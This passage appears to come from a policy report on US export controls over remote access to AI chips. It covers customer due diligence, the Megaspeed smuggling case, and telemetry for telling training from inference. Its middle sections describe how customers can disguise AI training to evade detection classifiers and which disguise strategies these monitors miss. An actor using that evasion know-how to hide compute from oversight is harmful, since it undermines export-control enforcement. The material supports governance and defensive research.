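When a provider finds a red flag, BIS expects it to inquire and then reconsider all the information together. A red flag does not prove a violation or oblige the provider to reject the customer, and the deal can go ahead if the answers explain it. Otherwise, the provider should withdraw, or give BIS the facts, for example in a licence application, and wait. If it proceeds without resolving the red flag, it risks a finding that it had knowledge.

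The explanation should come with evidence the provider can check. Suppose a Vietnamese retailer asks for 500 H100s, far more than its website traffic justifies. The retailer could resolve the doubt with a contract showing that it is about to take over a larger retailer's online shop, but not with a second email insisting that the order is correct. Providers often fail at this step by asking the same person the same question until the answer sounds acceptable.

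BIS also tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to tell potential customers not to discuss what the product is for. BIS usually treats such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty. It also wants firms to have procedures for passing red flags from junior staff to senior officials, and it warns that a firm without them may be self-blinding.

The provider should record its questions, the answers and the reasons for its decision. Part 762 of the EAR generally requires companies to keep records of regulated transactions for five years. A rental that counts only as a service may fall outside that requirement, but the provider still needs these records if it later has to show what it knew. Many companies keep the customer's certificate but not the reasons for their decision, so an investigator can see that someone noticed a problem but not why the company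 went ahead.

These checks cover the customer only when it signed. Section 744.24 also applies to later changes of use, so the provider should check again when a customer renews, asks for more chips or gets a new owner. For example, a Korean company might rent 1,000 H100s in Japan and then sell itself to a group based in Shanghai. The chips, users and contract stay the same, but the provider is now supplying a company with a Chinese ultimate parent and, if it knows this, probably needs a licence. Providers can reduce the risk of missing such a change by requiring customers to report changes of control and by searching company registers again at fixed intervals.

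### Customer checks as a term of a licence

For some chips, BIS has made customer checks part of the licence application. Since January 2026, it has reviewed applications to export H200-class chips from the United States to users in China and Macau case by case; before that, it presumed denial. The H200 is an Nvidia chip with the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) defines the class as chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

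To qualify for this review, the exporter must obtain and send BIS a description of how the company receiving the chips will check its own customers. The checks must keep out remote users involved in nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work, as well as military-intelligence users, ordinary military users and companies on the Entity List. These exclusions cover more kinds of users than § 744.22 does. The army logistics unit with its fuel-scheduling model, for instance, could not use these chips remotely.

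The exporter must also list any intended remote users located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. For a cloud provider in China, the list could include nearly every customer. The rule has no procedure for updating the list as the provider signs up new customers, although BIS could set one in the licence.

If the recipient sells cloud services, the exporter must also verify that the provider will not give barred users remote access to models trained on the chips. It must verify too that the provider will not transfer those models' weights to a user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. BIS promises to routinely confirm the accuracy of such statements, "using any methods it deems appropriate".

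According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), these terms make exporters require buyers to vet their own customers. But the terms apply only to chips going to China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, and a Malaysian-owned data centre was outside this policy. The most detailed rules on screening remote users therefore do not cover the foreign data centres that caused the concern about remote access.

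### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule, separate from the EAR and based mainly on emergency economic powers, that would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* explains that providers would have had to create a customer identification programme, verify foreign customers' identities and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. A provider that skipped these checks would have broken the rule even if all its customers were harmless.

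The proposal would also have required providers to report large training runs. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* points out that providers would have had to decide which customers might be training a model that had to be reported. The firm expected the proposal to cover a fairly narrow group, such as the largest cloud companies and some data centre operators. The department could also have blocked or restricted some customers' use of cloud services.

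In its comments on the proposal, i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the department had not explained what an adequate "risk-based" programme would contain. It also argued that the definition of a provider did not account for how little some companies can learn about the people using their systems. A company that leases bare servers to another cloud provider, for example, may see only that provider's account. The association added that the reporting duty had no workable test, and it wanted the department to promote voluntary programmes against abuse first.

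The department never finished the rule. In May 2026, AGORA, a public database of AI laws, still listed the whole proposal as not finalised in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Arnold & Porter (2024) traces the identity checks to President Trump's order of January 2021, and the duties concerning foreign resellers and AI training to President Biden's order of October 2023. Trump's revocation of Biden's order therefore removed the basis for the reporting duty but not for the identity checks.

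### Which checks are compulsory

BIS calls resolving red flags a "duty", but it also notes that its know-your-customer guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". Failing to inquire is therefore not normally a violation in itself, but when a licence requirement depends on knowledge, BIS can use the failure as evidence of that knowledge.

The November 2026 rule complicates this, because BIS describes the due diligence in it as "required". But a provider that fails to check its customers has probably broken no rule if they all turn out to be Japanese, since § 744.24 would not have required a licence.

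| Check or duty | Source | Status | Effect of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a licence before knowingly supplying a large customer based in a D:5 country or Macau | § 744.24 | Law | A violation |
| Keeping records of transactions under the EAR | Part 762 | Law | A violation, even if the transaction was lawful |
| Due diligence on customers and their owners | November 2026 rule | Required, according to BIS, as part of complying with § 744.24 | Evidence of knowledge if a licence was needed |
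| Describing the recipient's checks and listing remote users | January 2026 rule | Condition for case-by-case licence review | Presumption of denial |
| Resolving red flags | Supplement No. 3 to part 732 | Guidance on the knowledge standard | BIS may infer knowledge |
| Customer certificates, site visits, extra scrutiny at 10 megawatts | May 2025 guidance | Advice | Weaker evidence of knowledge |
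| Verifying the identity of every foreign customer | 2024 proposal | Not in force | None |

A contract can make the advice to screen users binding. If a data centre operator has promised its chip supplier that it will screen users and fails to do so, it may lose its supply of chips or face a claim for damages, even though BIS could not fine it for that failure alone.

### A Singapore reseller with a secret client

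In February 2027, a Singapore reseller asks a Japanese-owned data centre in Osaka for 1,000 H100s for four months. The reseller is acting for a single client, which it does not name. The chips have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, so the data centre needs a licence if it knows that the client is based in China and the exception for recommender systems does not apply.

The data centre checks the reseller and finds a company that has traded since 2018, has a real office and belongs to its two Singaporean founders. When the data centre asks who the client is, the reseller says a confidentiality agreement prevents it from answering. This is a red flag, so the data centre can no longer simply take the reseller's word. But it is not yet aware of a high probability that the client is Chinese, because the client could be a Korean game studio with a secret project.

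The data centre next asks only where the client's ultimate parent is based. The reseller responds with a signed statement that the client is not on the Entity List and will use the chips for "commercial AI". The statement does not answer the question, because most Chinese companies are not on the Entity List. BIS's advice would be to refuse the order or take the facts to BIS. If the data centre accepts the order instead, BIS could argue that the company stopped asking because it expected a bad answer. The data centre could reply that many clients want secrecy, and the result would probably depend on what its managers wrote to each other.

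The day before the service starts, the reseller sends a set-up form for the 1,000-chip cluster. The form lists twelve engineers who need accounts to train a language model, all with email addresses at a well-known Beijing company. **Once the data centre's technician reads this form, the data centre can no longer claim it didn't know.** The technician knows who will use the chips, how many there are and what they are for, and because the technician learned this on the job, it counts as the data centre's knowledge too. If the data centre starts the service the next morning without a licence, BIS has strong evidence of a knowing violation.

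The case is harder if the engineers use neutral email addresses and the Beijing company's name first appears in a support request three weeks later. The data centre could argue that the only transfer happened on the first day, when it did not know about the company. BIS can answer that it regards continuing service as needing permission too, since it requires data centres that had such customers before the rule to get a licence to keep serving them. The data centre's safest course is to suspend the service and apply for a licence.

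### Cost, privacy and the advantage of knowing little

BIS may underestimate how long such checks take. It expected the January 2026 rule to add 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems far too little time for an application that has to describe a foreign company's customer checks and list its remote users from eight places.

The cost is still small compared with the price of a large rental. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, the Osaka order would be worth about $5.8 million, so even a week of a lawyer's time would add little. The same checks would make no sense for a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. Providers can reasonably limit full ownership tracing to large orders and investigate small ones only when a red flag appears. But this will miss some small weapons projects, which the controls cover regardless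 of size.

Resellers have a stronger privacy objection than direct customers. Many companies already publish their headquarters' location, but a reseller that reveals its clients may lose them to the provider, and a client may not want competitors to learn that it is training a model. An independent auditor could learn the client's identity and tell the provider only where the client's parent company is based and whether the stated use is credible. BIS recommends using auditors to verify data centres' claims about themselves, but it has not said whether it would accept one for this purpose. The provider would also have to trust the auditor on a question for which BIS may hold the provider responsible.

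The most serious objection is that the rules reward providers for learning little about their customers. A provider that asks every customer about its owners and plans will find more red flags than one that asks only for a credit card, and each red flag creates work and legal risk. The ban on self-blinding does little about a provider that never thought to ask these questions.

Chip suppliers can put some pressure on data centres to find out where their users are based. Suppliers that follow the May 2025 guidance will ask a data centre whether its users are based in China, and a data centre that never asked its users cannot answer. This pressure works when the data centre needs new chips from a careful supplier, but not when it already has enough or buys them second-hand. A duty to identify large customers, with a penalty for failing to ask, would more reliably remove the advantage of not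 knowing who they are. The 2024 proposal would have created such a duty for American providers, but would have covered a foreign data centre only if it resold an American provider's services.

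## Distinguishing AI training from other computing

Cloud providers do not normally read their customers' code or data, so a provider that has rented out 2,000 chips for product recommendations would have trouble checking whether the customer is training a language model instead. Without reading either, it can still measure things such as how many chips are busy, how much electricity they draw and how much data passes between them.

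Many cases don't need this evidence. BIS wrote § 744.24 to cover both training and running advanced models, so a data centre with a large Chinese customer usually needs a licence whether the customer trains models or runs them. The type of work matters when a customer claims the exception for recommender systems. It also matters under the May 2025 policy statement, because all three situations it describes involve training.

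### What a provider can see

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, sorted the information that providers hold by how much it reveals about a customer's work. Account details and bills show who is paying, which chips they reserved and for how many hours. Providers also measure the power drawn by a cluster (a group of connected machines) and the traffic between its machines, and some record how busy each chip's processor and memory are. Providers usually do not collect the customer's code or data.

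In 2023, Egan and Heim discussed identity checks for large computing customers, drawing on the rules for banks. In 2024, Heim and colleagues examined what those customers do with the chips. In six interviews with large and small providers, they learned that many already collect technical measurements to improve their services. Bills are hard for customers to falsify but show little about the work being done. Customers can change the pattern of power use or network traffic by changing their programs, though this usually slows the computing.

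The provider built the network, so it knows which chips can exchange data fast enough to work on one large task. It can measure how much data enters and leaves the cluster even if encryption hides the content. It can also see from storage records how much data the customer brought and how often the customer saves large files. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training in case a machine fails, which can leave a regular pattern in those records.

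What a provider sees also depends on the service it sells. If it manages the customer's jobs, it may know when each program started and which chips ran it. If it rents out bare servers, the customer controls the operating system, and the provider may be unable to read the chips' built-in sensors. It can still see billing records, network traffic and power use.

### How the main kinds of work differ

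Training repeats a cycle of three steps. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions from a batch of data. In the backward pass, the program calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors. In the optimiser update, it adjusts the parameters. Running a finished model, called inference, needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update was the most helpful step for recognising training. They expect memory speed to limit this step, so the chip draws less power during it.

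The typical patterns are as follows, though individual customers may depart from them:

| Work | Chips and time | Traffic | Activity and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (first training on a large dataset) | Hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months | Heavy between chips, light with the outside | Steady, with a repeating cycle; large files saved at intervals |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) | From one chip to hundreds, for hours or days | Like pre-training, on a smaller scale | The same cycle for a shorter time; a finished model comes in and a changed one goes out |
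| Running a finished model | Any number, often with no end date | Many requests in and answers out | Rises and falls with demand; few large files saved |
| Recommender system | Often permanent | Requests from an app or shop, and a stream of records about users | Follows users' daily habits, with regular retraining; very large tables of users and products |
| Scientific computing | From one chip to thousands, often for a fixed period | Often heavy between machines, light with the outside | Steady or in phases; large files of results |

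These patterns overlap even when nobody is hiding anything. A company that uses a finished model to summarise ten million documents overnight keeps its chips as busy as a training run would, with no users sending requests. A long climate simulation, like pre-training, generates heavy internal traffic and saves files regularly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and the developer updates it according to how good they are. The chips may spend most of their time writing answers, so this form of training looks like inference for long stretches.

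### Estimating the amount of training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A provider can estimate it from its own records:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other.

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 60 days (5,184,000 seconds). At the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the rental could supply at most about 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Heim and colleagues assumed 34% utilisation in their own example. The limits used below are 20% for a poorly organised run and 50% for a well organised one.

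| Utilisation | Training compute | Text on which it could train a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.4 trillion tokens |
| 34% | 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations | 4.2 trillion tokens |
| 50% | 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations | 6.1 trillion tokens |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The last column assumes six operations per parameter for each token, with two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass.

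The result depends heavily on the assumed peak speed. With 8-bit numbers, the same rental could in theory supply about 10²⁵ operations. Heim and colleagues calculated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Their figures imply a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second per chip. At 989 trillion and the same utilisation, the run would need about 38,000 chips. An investigator presenting such an estimate should state the number format and peak speed behind it.

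The 60-day rental comes to 1.44 million GPU-hours, about half of what DeepSeek reported for training V3. The 1,000 H100s exceed the 12,000,000 TPP threshold from the first day, so BIS would not need the estimate to show a significant volume of computing power. But the estimate is useful for checking what a customer says it did. A customer might claim, for example, that it only fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens of medical text. That needs about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 1,000 H100s at 34% utilisation would perform in about two minutes. There may be an innocent explanation for the rest of the 60 days, such as repeated experiments or idle chips, but the provider has good reason to ask for it.

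An estimate based on the bill gives only an upper limit on the computing used to train any one model, because the customer might have trained one large model or twenty small ones, or run a chatbot. Readings of each chip's activity can replace the assumed utilisation with a measured figure, but power use alone is a rough substitute because it does not rise in proportion to computing speed.

### Results with ordinary users

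Researchers have had considerable success in recognising work that nobody tried to disguise. Heim and colleagues described a 2022 dataset with readings from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips in an MIT computing cluster. Classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, distinguished ten types of AI model in these data with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that such studies used more standardised software and fewer types of hardware than real providers do. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if providers had to report suspicions to a regulator.

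Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered training and inference with 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 other activities, including idling. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The operator's software cannot alter the sensor's readings, but someone has to install and protect the sensor. The study did not test the method on other chips.

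Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip. A classifier trained on eight of these models and tested on undisguised work on the ninth was at least 99.4% accurate, whichever model was left out. The data-centre tests used at most eight chips, so they do not directly show how well the method works on a cluster of 1,000.

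### Results with users who hide training

A customer that has promised not to train a model may try to hide training by mixing it with permitted work or changing its rhythm. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four such strategies with 680 more recordings. For each strategy, they used a classifier that had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training for three strategies, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. An additional rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. Since they designed the rule after finding this weakness, the higher figure is weak evidence about disguises that nobody has tried. All four strategies made training slower, by 28% to 69%.

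In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then improved the classifier. Its accuracy across all their data, including the disguised runs, was 98.2%. On disguises missing from its training data, it averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% when the average includes users who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. In the tests with those users, it caught between 43% and 87% of disguised runs. Disguises that spread training over several chips were easier to detect, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of them, because the traffic between chips gave further clues. This is encouraging for export controls, which mainly concern large clusters.

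Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the monitor an advantage, because processing the same amount of text takes about three times as much energy in training as in inference. But a provider that sees only the power use does not know how much text the customer processed. The extra energy makes training expensive to hide, but power use alone does not identify it, because a busy inference service can use as much energy as a smaller training run.

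Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the current that a chip draws during the work its operator has declared, then looks for departures from that record. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters. The system flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also found all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds.

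The reference must include all the permitted work and no hidden training. If inspectors left out part of the permitted work, the system usually raised constant alarms, which at least showed that something was wrong. If the operator secretly ran training while inspectors were recording, the system could later miss training without any sign of failure. Kimpson did not test an operator that adjusted its disguise in response to the detector.

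Kimpson's system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 1,000 chips produced false alarms at that rate for 60 days, inspectors would receive more than 160,000. They would need a further test, such as whether hundreds of connected chips changed their behaviour together.

All these results depend on readings that the inspector can trust. A tenant on a managed cloud may control only its own programs, but a data centre that helps its customer hide training could replace the chips' real readings with false ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) says current chips offer little trusted data, and instead proposes measuring how quickly a chip responds to test computations. Delays can reveal that the chip is busy, even if the inspector trusts neither the chip nor its host machine.

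The accuracy of a provider's energy figures can be uncertain even if nobody has tampered with them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) reports that Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of ±5% for power readings on two old chip generations, but no accuracy figure for the energy counter on the A100's processor. A defence lawyer could therefore question how precise the provider's figures are.

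### What the records prove in law

Each type of record supports a different part of a case:

| Record | What it can help to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved | The volume of computing power under § 744.24 | Whether the customer used them, and for what |
| Hours of use | An upper limit on training compute | Whether there was one large run or many small ones |
| Network layout and traffic | Which chips worked together, and whether sites exchanged data | What they calculated |
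| Power and chip activity | That training probably took place | What kind of model it produced, and for whom |
| Storage | The size of the dataset and of the saved files | Their content and purpose |
| Payments | Who paid the provider | Who will receive the model |

None of the technical records reveals a military purpose. In the earlier example of the Singapore company, the customer trained a model on satellite images of naval bases but claimed to be estimating crop yields. Training the same program on the same number of rice-field images would produce nearly the same power use, traffic and files. To prove a violation of § 744.6, BIS would need the images, a contract or messages about the Intelligence Bureau.

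A classifier that detects training accurately can still flag mostly honest customers if few are lying. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 customers who say they do no training, and ten of them are lying. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If these rates applied to whole customers, the provider would catch all or nearly all of the ten liars but also flag about 30 honest customers, so three quarters of those flagged would be innocent. A single result is therefore a reason to inquire, and it becomes much stronger evidence if the customer's bill, traffic and saved files also indicate training.

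Readings taken during a rental may show what the provider knew when it let the service continue, but not what the chip manufacturer knew when it shipped the servers. An alarm from monitoring software is stronger evidence of knowledge if a manager read it.

### Checking a claim to the recommender exception

The studies examine whether a chip is training a model, but the exception depends on the kind of model. A retailer has to train its recommender system before using it and retrain it as products and tastes change. The exception can cover both training and running such a system, but it covers neither for a general language model. Proof that a chip is doing training or inference therefore doesn't establish whether the exception applies.

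The research offers little direct evidence on how to tell recommender systems apart from language models. Gargiulo and Kulp used only language models for their AI recordings, and Kimpson used a single small model of a similar design. Rahman and Tajdari describe tests with image, language and speech models but mention no recommender system. Older recommender systems may be recognisable because they spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables. But some newer ones share the basic design of language models, so they are probably harder to tell apart from outside.

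Kimpson's approach would need new tests before a provider could rely on it for the exception. The retailer would declare its recommender work, and the provider would watch for anything else. That declared work would have to include training, whereas the declared work in the experiment consisted only of inference and idling. Kimpson found that adding training to the reference made the system miss other training.

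The Japanese data centre that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer would do best to combine simpler evidence. It could put the recommender work on its own group of chips and compare their load with the shop's traffic. Requests should rise when shoppers are awake, and the retailer should be able to link each round of retraining to new sales data. Several weeks of constant computing with almost no outside traffic would not fit this pattern. A shopping chatbot would have the same daily rhythm as the recommender, though, so the data centre would also have to ask what the requests do.

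Monthly averages can hide a breach. If the retailer uses 1,000 of its chips to train a language model for eight hours each night, that work averages only 333 chips over the month. But during those hours the training uses about 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold. The data centre therefore needs hourly records for each chip.

Heim and colleagues suggest a way to check more without exposing business secrets. Some processors, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can confirm which program is running without revealing the data to the provider. An independent auditor could examine the retailer's recommender program, and the chips could later confirm that they ran the approved version. The auditor would still have to judge whether the program was a commercial recommender system. The checks would also have to cover every chip, or the retailer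 could train its language model on the rest.

### Training split among several providers

A customer can also divide one training run among several providers so that none sees all of it. In the earlier example, four unrelated data centres each rent 700 H100s to one Chinese developer. Over 60 days at 34% utilisation, each data centre would estimate about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, while the developer would have used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ in total. Each data centre's records would be accurate, but none would show the size of the whole run.

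If the four groups train the model at the same time, they have to exchange updates. Heim and colleagues note that records of data entering and leaving a cluster can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part. Large encrypted transfers at regular intervals to the same three data centres would be a strong clue. File backups might produce similar traffic, so investigators would want to match the transfers with the training cycle at each site.

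The developer could instead start training the model with one provider and then move the unfinished model to the next. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring the speed of computing as well as the total amount. A customer with enough chips for a very large run then stands out even if it leaves after two weeks. Measuring speed helps less when the developer uses a modest number of chips at each site, as in the 700-chip example.

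Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 argument by Seferis and Fist that regulators can detect training split across providers, and add that detection works only if each provider can recognise the training on its own chips. Someone must then compare the providers' records and establish that the accounts belong to the same developer, which may have used a different company name at each site.

Even proof that the developer trained one model at four sites might not establish a violation of § 744.24. Each site is below the threshold, so BIS would have to show that the sites were linked data centres. Morrison Foerster says digital links can count. But if the developer only sent updates over the internet between four separate rentals, the operators could argue that the customer had linked its own programs and that the data centres remained independent.

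## Gathering evidence of remote use across borders

BIS would have to obtain the records of the four data centres before it could compare them, and some of the operators may be foreign companies with no office in the United States. Investigators therefore tend to start with evidence that is easier to obtain, such as an American supplier's sales files. From these files they can often learn where chips went, but rarely who used them afterwards.

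### Suppliers, customs records and insiders

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS demand records and issue subpoenas, which are orders, enforceable in federal court, to testify or hand over documents. A server manufacturer can supply purchase orders, serial numbers, delivery addresses and its emails with the buyer. If a salesperson discussed the data centre's Chinese tenants in those emails before delivery, they help prove what the manufacturer knew when it shipped the servers. The manufacturer usually learns much less after delivery, except through technical support. If an engineer at a Beijing company asks for help with a cluster in Malaysia, the request identifies a remote user.

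Customs declarations list the goods, their value, the seller and the buyer. Commercial databases compile them, so journalists can trace large purchases without a subpoena. The declaration for a server looks the same whether a Malaysian bank or a Chinese developer will use it, so customs records cannot prove remote use. But investigators can compare the number of chips declared with the number running in the buyer's data centres.

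Insiders can identify the customer. A company may disclose its own violation in the hope of a lower penalty, or an employee may contact BIS without the company's approval. An account manager at a data centre could tell investigators which Chinese company was behind an anonymous account, and a capacity planner could tell them how many chips it used. BIS would want documents to support what informants say, since they may hold a grudge or want a lower penalty.

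Messages are often the best evidence of knowledge, because they are dated and people write them before expecting an investigation. With a warrant, agents can seize a phone or obtain emails from an American provider. Encryption protects a message in transit between phones, but agents can still read it on a phone that they have unlocked or that a participant hands over.

### What BIS can compel from a foreign data centre

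An American cloud company cannot keep its records from investigators by storing them in Japan. A subpoena covers documents under the company's control, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce customers' data under a valid warrant even if the data is abroad.

BIS has much less power over a Malaysian operator with no American parent, office or staff. Part 762 of the EAR requires companies abroad to produce, on request, the records that the EAR oblige them to keep. But American agents cannot search a building in Malaysia without the Malaysian government's permission, and the operator could argue that it never had to keep records of a computing service. This argument is weaker for large rentals that § 744.24 now covers.

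Prosecutors can also ask a foreign government to collect evidence. The United States has a mutual legal assistance treaty with Malaysia, under which each country gathers evidence for the other's criminal cases. Such requests are slow, and countries often refuse them if the conduct would not be a crime under their own laws. An American prosecutor would probably get help more easily in a case about forged documents, which are illegal almost everywhere, than in one about a rental to a Chinese customer that involved no deception.

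Foreign governments also need help gathering evidence. In early 2025, Singapore was investigating whether buyers had deceived the suppliers of servers that went to Malaysia. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States for information because it did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. Around the same time, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received (Fortune, 2025). Such monitoring could detect a server leaving Malaysia, but not a customer logging in from Beijing, because the server stays in Malaysia.

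Records inside China are the hardest to obtain. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations there to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without official approval. A developer in Shanghai could therefore cite this law to refuse an American request.

BIS's strongest leverage over a foreign operator is its control of the operator's future supply of chips. BIS announced in October 2022 that if a foreign government prevented an inspection of a company for 60 days, it would start to place that company on its Unverified List, which makes American exports to the company harder. After another 60 days, BIS could add the company to the Entity List. An operator that wants more chips therefore has a reason to show BIS its customer contracts, even though no American court could make it do so.

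### Inspections and the people who carry them out

In an end-use check, officials visit a foreign buyer, either before BIS grants a licence or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be and used as declared. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending in September 2025, according to a summary of the BIS annual report by the law firm Diaz Trade Law. This averages about 25 checks per country across all controlled products.

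The most recent staffing figures come from *FY27 BIS Budget*, the testimony that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave to a House committee in July 2026. Kessler reported 299 positions in the enforcement unit and 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad. Some positions may be vacant, so the number of people at work could be lower.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
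| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The unit had already grown. Peters (2026), the official in charge of it, testified in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that its funding in fiscal year 2025 was $87 million. A Senate report of December 2024 had counted only 11 export control officers abroad (Fortune, 2024), though that count may not cover the same jobs as Kessler's 25. Kessler still told the House committee that his officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle".

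BIS has also made poor use of some checks. A May 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that BIS had no detailed procedures for these checks and did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable result. In June, the Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that officers verified less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong.

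More inspectors would help against smuggling but would do less about remote use. An inspector in Malaysia can count servers and read their serial numbers, but the servers will be at the location listed in the export papers even if a Beijing developer is renting all of them. To learn about the developer, the inspector needs the operator's contracts and usage records for the whole rental, and may get neither in a one-day visit.

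### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used commercial trade records to trace Megaspeed's purchases. It found that a Malaysian subsidiary had quickly acquired nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company under US restrictions.

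Aivres Systems is the California branch of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States had restricted for supplying supercomputing hardware to the Chinese military. According to Tom's Hardware, the export rules allowed Aivres to buy and resell Nvidia's products because it was an American company. Its servers went to facilities in Malaysia and Indonesia run by Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix. These facilities appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which the New York Times described as "not necessarily illegal".

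Three violations were possible, and each needs different evidence. If Megaspeed sent chips on to China, the export needed a licence because of its destination. If Megaspeed was really a Chinese company despite its Singapore registration, it failed the headquarters test, and its suppliers needed a licence even for chips that never left Malaysia. If it was a genuine Singapore company that only rented out computing power, its business before November 2026 was probably lawful unless it knowingly served a prohibited use, such as military intelligence.

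Suspicion of smuggling grew when Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed's imports did not appear to match the chips running in its known data centres. Crypto News Navigator, which summarised the report, said American investigators were also examining whether the company was Chinese in practice, and Singapore's police were checking for breaches of local law.

Investigators can find missing chips by comparing a company's imports with the power its data centres draw. Suppose a company imports 10,000 H100s, in servers that hold eight chips and draw about 10 kilowatts each. If the servers in its only known data centre draw 5 megawatts at full load, about 4,000 chips are running there and 6,000 are unaccounted for. The company may have smuggled them, stored them while it waits for more power, or installed them at a site that investigators don't know about. The gap shows investigators where to look next,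 but not who is using the 4,000 chips in the data centre.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a joint account of the investigation on 16 November. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

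The New York Times had described the handover differently a week earlier. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents in August 2025 to say that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler had instructed them to follow procedure strictly, but other officials feared that the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work. The two departments did not mention the email in their joint account, which they published partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting.

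On 8 December 2026, prosecutors made their first formal allegations about Megaspeed. They charged Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China, "including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers" (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They allege that he financed purchases and coordinated shipments. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports a further allegation that a broker used a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers and send them to Megaspeed.

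The US attorney in Manhattan said that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The same article cites a report that several Megaspeed executives had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Neither link would by itself prove a military-intelligence use under § 744.22.

Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal investigation, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in early December that his company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Oreskovic reports that Huang also blamed diversion on leakage from a "customer's customer's customer", and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed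 because it would not open some boxes.

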